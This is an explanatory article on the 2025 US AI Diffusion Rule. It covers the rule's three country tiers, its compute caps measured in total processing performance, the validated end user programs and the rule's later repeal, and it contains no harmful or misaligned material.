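# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers, compute caps and what they show about forecasting the spread of AI

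## What the rule was and why it was written

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips companies could ship to most countries and restricted the export of the most powerful AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, under the title *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Four months later, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of the rule's text from the regulations.

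BIS used "diffusion" to mean the spread across borders of the chips that data centers use to train and run AI models, and of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The rule did not cover ordinary use of AI over the internet, so a country could be short of both chips and weights and still have many people using the best models.

### Export controls, licenses and presumptions

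An export control is a legal limit on sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States controls both weapons and dual-use items, which *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) defines as items with both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use because the processor that runs a customer-service chatbot can also run a weapons simulation. The State Department licenses munitions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use goods. Until 1985, the dual-use licensing office was part of the International Trade Administration, which also promotes exports. The Reagan administration separated the two jobs, but the tension between selling technology and withholding it remained and also shaped the AI Diffusion Rule.

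BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number and a stated reason for control. Before shipping, an exporter checks whether the item is on the list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a license, the exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application. According to the Congressional Research Service, a reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and the departments must resolve any dispute within 90 days unless it is escalated to the President.

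License exceptions and presumptions can loosen or tighten this system. A license exception is a standing permission to export without applying, provided the exporter meets certain conditions. The Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception from the Obama years, let exporters send many listed items to low-risk countries once the foreign buyer had acknowledged the conditions in writing. It already divided the eligible countries into two tiers, so ranking destinations was not new in 2025. A presumption sets the default for exports that still need an application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows strong reasons to approve, while under a presumption of approval BIS needs strong reasons to refuse.

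Under what BIS calls the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also cover items that are made abroad and never enter the United States, if the maker used US technology, software or equipment. BIS used this power in 2020 to restrict chips that foreign factories made for the Chinese company Huawei, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Without it, a worldwide rule on AI chips would have had little effect, because much of the manufacturing happens outside the United States. But if a buyer can get a comparable product from a supplier that US controls don't reach, American firms lose a sale and the buyer is not deprived of anything. Since 1969, Congress has told the government to take such foreign availability into account.

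### Why chips and weights

To slow the spread of AI, BIS needed targets it could stop at a border, and it chose them by examining how developers build a model. Developers first design an architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations, and write it as code. At this stage the model's output is meaningless. Training feeds the model large amounts of data and adjusts its weights step by step until the output becomes useful. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competent team can reverse-engineer them with less effort than training new weights would take. BIS concluded that the scarce parts were the finished weights and the machines needed to produce them.

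Those machines are clusters of thousands of advanced chips, wired together to work on one training run for several months or more. BIS noted that leading developers had raised the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude over a decade and were still raising it severalfold each year. Companies have to make, sell and ship every chip, so an exporting government can count them. And because training takes so many chips, a few in the wrong hands are not enough to train a frontier model, the term for the most capable models at a given time.

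Unlike chips, model weights are a file, which a thief can copy and send anywhere at once. Developers usually build in safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon, but these are easier to remove for someone who holds the weights than for someone who can only send the model questions. While a diverted shipment of chips is a loss of known size, a single leak of weights may be permanent, and BIS gave this risk as a reason to start from a presumption of denial for weights.

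The argument depends on the premise that the most capable models will keep requiring very large clusters. BIS had decent grounds for this in early 2025. Researchers broadly agreed that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computing power performed better. BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities, though it acknowledged that better measures might emerge. But the premise is much less reassuring about models just behind the frontier, which get cheaper to train as methods improve, and BIS itself expected increasingly powerful models to be available from foreign sources.

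### From China to the whole world

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted China's access to chip technology one company at a time, by adding firms such as Huawei to a blacklist called the Entity List. In October 2022 BIS began controlling the technology itself, by requiring a license to export advanced AI chips, or much of the equipment for making them, to China. The stated worry was that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips for weapons design, faster battlefield decisions and mass surveillance.

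The October 2023 update closed gaps in the first version. Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, had made products for China that fell just under the 2022 performance limits, so BIS changed how it measured chips. It also extended the license requirement to more countries of concern, and began requiring a license for chips sent anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. At least on paper, a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the control just by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country.

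A year later, in October 2024, BIS extended its validated end user program to data centers (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). Since 2007 the program had let approved companies receive certain goods without a separate license for each shipment. A data center applicant had to list its current and potential customers, describe its physical security and cybersecurity, and let US officials inspect the site. Its national government also had to give the US government assurances about safe use. Once approved, the applicant had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, how they were being used and for whom.

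These steps contain most of the tools that BIS used in January 2025: performance thresholds, country lists, the headquarters test and approved data centers. The earlier controls, by BIS's own account, rested on the judgment that even small numbers of advanced chips were dangerous in certain hands, while the AI Diffusion Rule dealt with large numbers of chips held by everyone else. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in places with no license requirement, though it named neither the companies nor the reports at that point and didn't estimate how many chips had leaked. This is enough evidence that smuggling happened, but BIS also didn't estimate how much of it a worldwide license requirement would have stopped.

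### What BIS wanted, and the three parts of the rule

BIS gave three reasons for acting, and they do not all point the same way.

The first reason was the risk of theft and diversion. Any export of advanced models, or of the means to make them, raises the chance that a hostile government or a terrorist group will get them, and BIS held that some risk remained even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country. Taken alone, that risk would be a reason to export nothing. The second reason was the benefit of AI development abroad. Foreign companies may find uses for AI in medicine, education or climate research that American firms would miss, and they need many chips to do so. The third was American leadership in the AI industry, which BIS treated as a national security interest in itself. US developers might need to build large clusters abroad and store their models there to serve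 foreign customers well.

As a compromise, the rule let the technology spread in stages. BIS expected that a delay between the frontier and the rest of the world would leave time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the strongest weights and largest clusters spread. The rule was therefore meant to slow diffusion to most countries and to prevent it only for the arms-embargoed group.

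The rule had three parts:

- **Chips.** Exporters would need a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS then cut large holes in this requirement. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could mostly use a license exception, and so could buyers of small quantities nearly everywhere else. Larger orders for the countries in between counted against a fixed national allocation, unless the buyer had become a validated end user. For China and the other arms-embargoed countries the existing strict treatment continued. Commentators soon called the three groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.
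- **Model weights.** Exporters would need a license to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) that model weights had never faced export restrictions before. Weights that a developer had published for anyone to download stayed free.
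- **Security conditions.** Companies that stored advanced weights or built large clusters abroad would have to protect them. For validated end users, BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) listed compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, along with checks on staff, ownership and suppliers.

BIS deliberately put no new limits on access through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software send requests to another company's model. A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Brazil could keep using the strongest American models while the weights stayed in Virginia. This let BIS claim that the rule both protected the most advanced AI and shared its benefits. It also left these users dependent on a supplier that could withdraw access, unlike users with the chips or weights in their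 own country.

### Four dates

BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January, five days before the administration changed. Chip and AI executives had already objected that it would hold back development, and European Union officials worried about their supply of chips.

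Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, or with some of its security requirements until January 2026. BIS set the delay to give them time to learn the rule and comment on it. The delay also gave the new administration four months to drop the rule before anyone had to comply.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would issue a formal regulation to repeal the rule and a replacement later. The head of the bureau, Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Despite the press release's headline, the rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster observed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that this left lawyers unsure about the parts that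 only codified earlier BIS guidance.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through a narrower rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aimed mainly at foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The new rule removed the worldwide license requirement for chips and the control on model weights. It kept a few provisions, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

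BIS stated in the repeal that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Because the caps never held a country back, data on where chips went after 2025 can be used to test the assumptions behind the rule, but not to measure its effects.

### Why forecasters care

Scenarios about the future of AI often describe its spread simply as high or low, or fast or slow. Such claims are hard to test. Two people can agree that diffusion will be "high" by 2027 while one means chatbot users in Nigeria and the other means training clusters in the Gulf, and when 2027 comes neither can be shown to be wrong.

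The AI Diffusion Rule had to be exact enough for exporters to obey. It put every country in a category and measured the combined computing power of different chips in a single unit, total processing performance (TPP). It also set dated limits. By default, the licensed chips in a Tier 2 country could reach 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Given good enough data, someone could check a forecast such as "Brazil will have more than 790 million TPP of advanced AI chips by the end of 2027." BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of its allocation each country had used, but there was little to record because the license requirement was not enforced.

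BIS had to forecast to set some of the caps, although the caps were not predictions of what countries would buy. For the larger allocations it offered approved data-center companies, BIS estimated the size of the clusters used to train the leading models and how fast they would grow over three years. It declined to give figures for any year after 2027 because national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were still changing.

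## How countries were sorted into three tiers

BIS divided the world into three tiers. It drew up a new list of 18 partner countries, which joined the United States in the tier with the freest access. An existing list of arms-embargoed countries became the tier with the least access, and all other countries fell in between. For each order, an exporter had to establish which country the chips were going to and where the company that would own them had its headquarters.

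### One new list, one old list and everyone else

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for choosing the partners. Each partner's government had to have taken measures against diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of advanced technology to buyers that US controls are supposed to exclude. Each partner also had to have an ecosystem that would "enable and encourage" companies to use advanced AI to advance the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies and partners.

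BIS worded the second criterion differently in the part of the rule explaining the control on model weights. There it listed the same countries but described an ecosystem that encourages AI activities with significant economic benefits, and it left out the shared security interests. A country with a strong AI industry and an independent foreign policy could meet this version but not the other. BIS did not explain the difference or publish an assessment of any country.

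Tier 3 was Macau plus Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Countries are on the list because the United States will not sell them weapons, regardless of how much AI computing power they have or how many chips pass through their ports. BIS had already used the list in its 2023 chip controls, and in January 2025 it left the chip rules for these destinations unchanged. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reported that the third group would now face further restrictions, which was true for model weights but not for chips.

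BIS defined Tier 2 by exclusion, as every destination except Macau, the countries in Country Group D:5 and the chosen partners. It included most of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and much of Europe. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) put the number of countries affected by the limits at 120, including China.

BIS identified the partners by the paragraph that listed them, and the middle group as "all other destinations". It did not call any of the groups a tier. The rule does mention "Computer Tier 3", but that is an unrelated category from older controls on computer exports.

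### The headquarters test

The headquarters test assigned a company to the country where it was headquartered or, if another company owned it, where its ultimate parent was headquartered. BIS had applied this test to Chinese companies since 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule also used it to separate Tier 1 companies from Tier 2 companies, so it now affected Brazilian and Polish buyers.

A data center can involve a landlord, a security contractor, an operator and many customers. BIS normally asked the owner of the computing hardware to apply for validated end user (VEU) status. If a different company operated the hardware, that company needed its own authorization.

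The table shows the usual treatment of data-center chips.

| Where the chips would be | Owner based in Tier 1 | Owner based in Tier 2 | Owner based in Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 country | License exception, with no country cap | Small orders without a license; otherwise a license or national VEU status | Presumption of denial |
| Tier 2 country | Small orders without a license; otherwise a license or universal VEU status | Small orders without a license; otherwise a license within the country allocation, or national VEU status | Presumption of denial |
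| Tier 3 country | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

A French firm building a data center in France is the easiest case. Its supplier can use the license exception for Tier 1 once the firm has signed a certification. The firm promises not to pass the chips to any company based or located outside Tier 1 without permission from BIS, and not to rent them to such a company for training a model powerful enough to fall under the weight control. The firm signs once, and the supplier has to send the certification to BIS only if the firm is receiving the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s or more.

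If the firm's ultimate parent were instead in the United Arab Emirates, the firm would lose the Tier 1 exception, even though its building, its staff and the French laws that apply to them would be the same. It could still buy a small quantity each year without a license, or apply for national VEU status in France. For a larger order under an ordinary license, two BIS review policies seem to apply at once. One gives applications for a Tier 1 destination a presumption of approval, but the other limits that presumption to a country allocation when the buyer's parent is outside Tier 1. BIS planned to count chips by destination and meant the allocations for Tier 2 countries, so it is unclear which country's total an order for France would have counted against.

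A US cloud company in Saudi Arabia would have the opposite combination, a Tier 1 owner in a Tier 2 country. It could not use the license exception for chips, which required the buyer to be both located and headquartered in Tier 1. It could instead apply for universal VEU status, a single authorization to build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, subject to limits on how much of its computing power it placed abroad. It would have to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site. A Saudi-owned competitor could not apply for universal status. It would need a national authorization for Saudi Arabia and another for each further country where it wanted to operate. The headquarters test therefore gave American and other Tier 1 cloud companies an advantage inside Tier 2 countries, even where the local company was just as careful with its chips.

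Being in Malaysia made almost no difference to how the rule treated a Chinese-owned firm. Its application faced a presumption of denial, and BIS also excluded it from the exception for small orders. The test depended on the ultimate parent, so a Malaysian company with a Chinese minority shareholder still counted as Malaysian. BIS looked at such stakes more closely when a company sought VEU status, requiring it to report ownership interests held from Tier 3 countries, apart from very small holdings in companies whose shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 exchange.

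### The split in the European Union

Ten members of the European Union were in Tier 1 and the other 17 were in Tier 2. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, 2025) noted that Tier 2 included every country admitted to the EU since 2004. These 13 countries are Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Cyprus and Malta. The other four EU members in Tier 2 were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

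The EU is a single market in which goods and companies are supposed to move freely between members, but under the certification for Tier 1 buyers, a German company could not have passed its chips to its own subsidiary in Czechia without US permission. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the member states and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) also reported fears that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

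The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected on the day of the announcement. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen also telephoned Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Standerski (2025), a secretary of state in Poland's digital ministry, told the Polish parliament in a written answer that Virkkunen had argued on the call that discrimination between member states was incompatible with the single market and that the EU expected Tier 1 treatment for all of them.

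This objection is a good point about trade, but it does not show that all 27 EU members met the criteria. Each member state enforces export controls itself, and their customs services and licensing offices may differ in quality. If BIS had evidence that diversion was a larger risk in some EU countries than in others, it had a reason to treat them differently, but it published no such evidence.

### Poland and Switzerland ask why

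Poland quickly asked why it had been placed in Tier 2. On 14 January 2025, according to Standerski, Polish officials complained to US embassy staff in Warsaw that Tier 2 status would make the country less attractive to investors. The Americans could not tell them which factors had kept Poland out of Tier 1. Two days later, officials from three Polish ministries raised the matter with the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology. The American side suggested that it might review the decision but gave no details.

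A member of the Polish parliament asked whether Poland's tier placement was due to its failure to pass a cybersecurity law that would exclude high-risk suppliers from its networks. Standerski described Poland's cyber defenses and their cooperation with American agencies, but did not identify a cause. The rule gives the member's theory some support, since BIS required companies with VEU status to remove certain Chinese-made chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. But that condition applied to companies, and nothing in the two published criteria shows that BIS considered a country's telecom suppliers when assigning tiers.

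Neither criterion required a military alliance. Ireland was in Tier 1 although it is outside NATO, and Poland, a NATO member, was in Tier 2. Polish officials nevertheless argued mainly that Poland belonged in Tier 1 because it was a close US ally, and press reports encouraged this reading by describing Tier 1 as a group of close allies. The membership of the tiers also caused confusion, and Standerski's answer to parliament mistakenly placed Luxembourg in Tier 1.

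Switzerland made the same complaint, also without success. Economics Minister Guy Parmelin told a newspaper that his government first had to understand the American reasons. "Do they want to slow down development in Switzerland?" he asked, as quoted in Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*. He avoided a question about whether the United States had first included Switzerland among the trusted countries and then removed it. Marcel Salathé of EPFL, one of the two federal technology institutes, told Swissinfo that researchers could not plan their chip needs for the next five years without knowing whether their orders would go through.

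The first criterion may explain Switzerland's placement. International talks on controlling new dual-use technologies had stalled, and Switzerland's main trading partners had drawn up their own national lists. The Swiss Federal Council's *Export controls* (2024) announced on 13 December 2024, a month before the rule, that Switzerland would bring its controls back into line with theirs. Swiss controls were therefore still behind those of its partners when BIS assigned the tiers. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to harmonise export controls for dual-use goods* (2025) reported in April that the new controls would take effect on 1 May. BIS stopped enforcing the rule less than two weeks later, so it is unknown whether the change would have been enough to move Switzerland to a higher tier. BIS had not said that this gap was the problem, and Parmelin was still asking for the reasons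 after the rule came out.

### Israel, Singapore, India and the UAE

Israel, Singapore, India and the UAE were also in Tier 2, which makes the criteria look harder to apply. These countries differ greatly in their relations with Washington and in how they control trade, yet all four had the same default terms as Poland and Switzerland.

The tiers can be roughly compared with an older American ranking, the two country groups in the Obama-era license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. BIS had placed Poland, Switzerland and India in the more trusted group and Israel, Singapore and Taiwan in the less trusted one, while the UAE was in neither. The AI Diffusion Rule put Taiwan in a higher tier and the other six together in a lower one. The changes may have been reasonable, since the older ranking was for dual-use goods in general and exporters could not use the exception to send advanced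 AI chips. Taiwan also manufactures most of those chips, which gave BIS a strong reason to keep trade with it simple. Still, BIS was clearly using a different measure of trust, which it did not publish.

Placement in Tier 2 also meant different changes for different countries. The UAE had needed licenses for advanced AI chips since BIS extended its controls in October 2023, while the requirement was new for Poland and Switzerland. India and China were the only countries eligible for the general version of the VEU program, so BIS had years of experience approving individual Indian companies. This history did not affect a country's default position in Tier 2.

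### How the rule's defenders answered

The Biden administration defended the rule mostly by pointing to the dangers of AI. The Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* (2025) reported a White House warning that powerful systems in the wrong hands could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. These dangers are a reason to have controls, but they don't help to decide whether Portugal should be in a different group from Spain.

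BIS answered the charge that Tier 2 was a punishment by arguing that small orders would need little more than a notice, that companies could use the country allocations to develop any model short of the frontier, and that those with strong security could get many more chips as validated end users. It also saw some risk of diversion even in allied countries. On this view, a Tier 2 country lost little unless it wanted to train the most advanced models, in which case it was fair to ask its companies for extra protection.

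The answer is reasonable for a university in Lisbon that needs a few hundred chips. It is weaker for a government trying to attract a large data center, because the investor can avoid the question by choosing Madrid. It also does not address the complaint from Poland and Switzerland, whose governments were asking how BIS had made its choice and what they would have to change.

### A weak measuring scale

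The three tiers rank how favorably the rule treated companies, but they don't necessarily rank the countries themselves. A Tier 1 company could generally get more chips with less paperwork than a Tier 2 company, which could get more than a Tier 3 company. BIS chose the Tier 1 countries by judging them on two criteria and took the Tier 3 countries from a list of arms embargoes, so a country's place in Tier 2 shows only that it was in neither of the other groups.

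BIS published no scores or thresholds for the top group either, so an outsider cannot tell how close Portugal came to Tier 1, whether it failed on diversion or on its AI ecosystem, or whether BIS judged Spain by the same standard. The diversion criterion is easier to measure, because a researcher could look up and compare countries' laws, inspections and prosecutions. The ecosystem criterion requires predicting whether a country's AI ecosystem will encourage firms to serve shared security interests, and two well-informed people could easily disagree about that.

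Tier 2 is too mixed to describe with one number. India has more than two thousand times as many people as Malta, but BIS gave both the same default allocation. Switzerland has some of Europe's leading technology institutes, while other countries in the tier had hardly any use for advanced chips. An analyst can infer a good deal from a country's Tier 2 status about the paperwork its companies would have faced, but very little about its demand for chips or the risk that they would be smuggled out.

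BIS also set no timetable for countries to move up a tier. It promised to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but that review was about quantities. It gave no date for reviewing the list of partners, no procedure for applying to join it and no description of the evidence a government should submit.

### What a government could do

A Tier 2 government could improve its terms without joining Tier 1. The most direct way was to formally assure the United States that it would protect advanced chips, and BIS could then as much as double the country's allocation. The Departments of State and Commerce would lead the talks. Companies could also prompt talks, because an applicant that wanted more than the allocation allowed was supposed to name the officials in the buyer's government whom BIS should contact.

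An agreement could also help local companies become national validated end users. It is unclear whether one was required. BIS wrote in one passage that the US might seek assurances from the host government before approving a company, but in another it required an arrangement between the two governments. If either government later withdrew from the arrangement, the company could lose its status, and a foreign company with universal status might lose its right to operate in the country.

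A government with no agreement could try to attract a Tier 1 cloud company, which would bring its own authorization. That would put more chips in the country, though under foreign ownership. The government could also tighten its export controls, as Switzerland did, and argue its case to Washington. Poland planned to submit formal comments by the 15 May 2025 deadline, and Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported in February that talks with the Trump administration would run until mid-May. None of these steps guaranteed Tier 1 status. Even a country that gave full assurances would have gone onto a separate list, which BIS published with no countries on it. A country on that list would have received a higher allocation, but its companies would still have been outside the Tier 1 exception.

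## How chips were counted and capped

BIS wrote its limits in total processing performance (TPP). A limit on the number of chips would soon have been out of date, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Commentators usually described the country allocation as a cap of 50,000 chips, but a country could have received many times that amount, because small orders and chips owned by approved data-center companies did not count against the allocation.

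### Total processing performance

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The formula used by the Bureau of Industry and Security starts from how many of these multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable.

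Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each step as two operations, so there is no need to double it again:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

With 8-bit numbers the H100 is about twice as fast, and its TPP is almost the same. For some chips the bit length makes a large difference, and BIS used whichever gave the highest TPP. It took the speed from the manufacturer's published claims, so TPP is a theoretical peak that a chip rarely reaches. Manufacturers also advertise a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros, but BIS ignored this figure. Exporters calculated the TPP of a server or an order by adding up the TPP of its chips.

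TPP also determined which chips the rule covered. A data-center chip needed a license if it had at least 4,800 TPP, or if it had at least 1,600 TPP and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its most advanced circuitry in square millimeters. BIS had added this second test in 2023. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests officials were worried about Chinese companies building large clusters from many chips that each fell below 4,800. Lowering the threshold to 1,600 without a density test would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips. The density test separates these from newer designs that pack more computing power into the same area.

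Chips below the thresholds did not count against a country's allocation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that these included the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. An H20 has about 2,400 TPP, so seven of them have slightly more TPP than one H100, yet a Tier 2 country could have imported thousands without using any of its allocation. Gaming chips of 4,800 TPP or more did need authorization, but exporters could send them almost anywhere outside Tier 3 under a separate license exception.

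Millions of TPP are hard for most people to picture, so most discussion of the rule used H100-equivalents, meaning the total TPP divided by the TPP of one H100. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, puts the country allocation at 49,901 H100s and the annual limit on small orders at 1,699. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, rounds these to 50,000 and 1,700.

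### Small orders

Under BIS's Low Processing Performance exception, a buyer in a Tier 2 country could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS applied the limit to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a company could not get more by splitting its order among suppliers or ordering through subsidiaries.

Before shipping, the supplier needed a signed statement from the buyer that the order would not put the buyer over its limit. The supplier had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. For shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the supplier also had to notify BIS in advance. Buyers themselves had to report reaching their annual limit. If a buyer lied about its earlier purchases, BIS might therefore not have found out until after the chips had left.

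BIS limited the exception to direct sales from abroad, which excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country. Many small buyers get their servers from a local reseller. A university in Chile, for example, would have had to order from a foreign supplier that shipped to it directly, or the reseller would have needed a license. This made the exception less useful to the universities and hospitals that the government said it was meant to help.

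The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify for the exception. This may well be true, but those orders could still contain only a small share of the chips. If nine customers buy 100 chips each and a tenth buys 50,000, 90% of the orders are small, but they contain less than 2% of the chips. The White House also called the exception an improvement over the status quo. It was for buyers in the United Arab Emirates, but Polish buyers would have had to file statements for chips they used to buy freely.

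Small orders did not count against the country allocation, and BIS did not limit how many unrelated buyers in one country could use the exception. A single buyer ordering the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have acquired about 5,100 H100s. Ten such buyers would have acquired 51,000, slightly more than the country's allocation.

If a Tier 1 company owned chips that another organization was going to operate, it could count them against the operator's annual limit instead of its own. An American cloud company could therefore have supplied several customers in Tier 2 countries with 1,700 H100s each, as long as the customers operated the chips themselves.

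A further exception covered chips on their way through the supply chain. Private companies outside Tier 3 could receive chips to develop products, assemble servers or store stock, and these chips did not count toward any country's allocation. A Malaysian factory could put 100,000 H100s into servers for American customers without affecting Malaysia's total. The factory had to keep records of how many chips entered and left, and could not use them to train AI models.

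### Licenses and the country allocation

A buyer without VEU status needed a license for a larger order. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips in the country reached 790 million TPP. After that it would apply a policy of denial, which is stricter than a presumption of denial.

The 790 million TPP covered all three years from 2025 to 2027. If a country used it up in the first year, its companies would have had no new allocation in 2026. BIS also did not divide the allocation among companies or reserve part of it for hospitals or public research, so one company could have taken the whole amount by applying first.

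BIS made it harder for a company to reserve chips it had no firm plan to buy. A license application had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, though the contract could depend on BIS granting the license. The license would normally last one year instead of the usual four, and the company had to ship the chips within that time.

Harithas estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. He described the allocation as more than double the computing power behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which was reportedly trained on about 25,000 older A100 chips. But that ratio compares the number of chips, not their computing power. An A100 has about 5,000 TPP, so 25,000 of them have about 125 million, and the allocation was more than six times that. By the standards of early 2025, this was substantial for a university system or a national AI program, but not for a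 country that wanted to host large commercial data centers.

A government that reached an agreement with the United States could have doubled its country's allocation to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s. According to the White House, such agreements would align the country's policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with US policies. Clean energy has little to do with smuggling, which suggests that the administration also saw the larger allocation as a bargaining tool.

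The allocation limited how many chips a country could add from the start of 2025. Chips that later broke, went missing, or left through relocation or resale would stop counting. BIS called this a limit on a country's "installed base", a term that normally means all the equipment in use at a given time. Deducting those chips fits that meaning, but BIS left out every chip that had arrived before 2025. If Singapore already had 30,000 H100s, it could still have received licenses for another 50,000.

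The overlap between BIS's two review policies would also have affected Tier 1 companies that applied for an ordinary license. Suppose an American company without validated end user (VEU) status wanted to send 5,000 H100s to its own data center in Malaysia after Malaysia had used up its allocation. One policy presumed approval and the other required denial. In its published questions and answers, BIS said that licensed chips count against the host country's allocation if the company is not a VEU, but it did not say which policy applies once the allocation is gone.

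### National validated end users

A company that wanted more chips than it could get under the allocation could apply to become a national validated end user. It would then have its own limit, separate from the country's. The limit rose every quarter until the start of 2027:

| Period | Limit per company and country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
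| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The caps are running totals, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 under the next quarter's cap of 120,000. The TPP figures convert almost exactly into round numbers of H100s, which suggests that BIS chose a number of H100s first and then multiplied it by 15,825.

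BIS forecast what clusters developers would need to train the most advanced models, then set each limit about 12 months behind that forecast. It treated 12 months as one generation of models. The forecast could be too high or too low.

Each limit applied to one company in one country. By 2027, a Saudi company with national validated end user status in both Saudi Arabia and Kenya could have had 320,000 H100-equivalents in each country, and two Saudi companies with that status in Saudi Arabia could have had 320,000 each there. BIS did not cap the number of national validated end users in a country, though it could refuse any application.

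A national applicant also had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a secure server nearby. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, since an ordinary network delay could also cause it.

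### Universal validated end users

Tier 1 companies with universal status had no fixed limit in TPP. BIS limited instead how they could spread their own computing power around the world, by applying three percentages to all the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries:

- at most 25% could be outside Tier 1
- at most 7% could be in any one country outside Tier 1
- for companies based in the United States, at most 50% could be outside the United States

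For example, an American cloud company with one million H100-equivalents must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can place up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. It would need at least four Tier 2 countries to reach 250,000, because three could hold only 210,000. It could then place the remaining 250,000 in partner countries such as Japan or Germany.

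A French company of the same size would face the same limits of 250,000 and 70,000 chips in Tier 2 countries, but it would not have to keep any chips in France. It could put the other 750,000 anywhere in Tier 1, including the United States.

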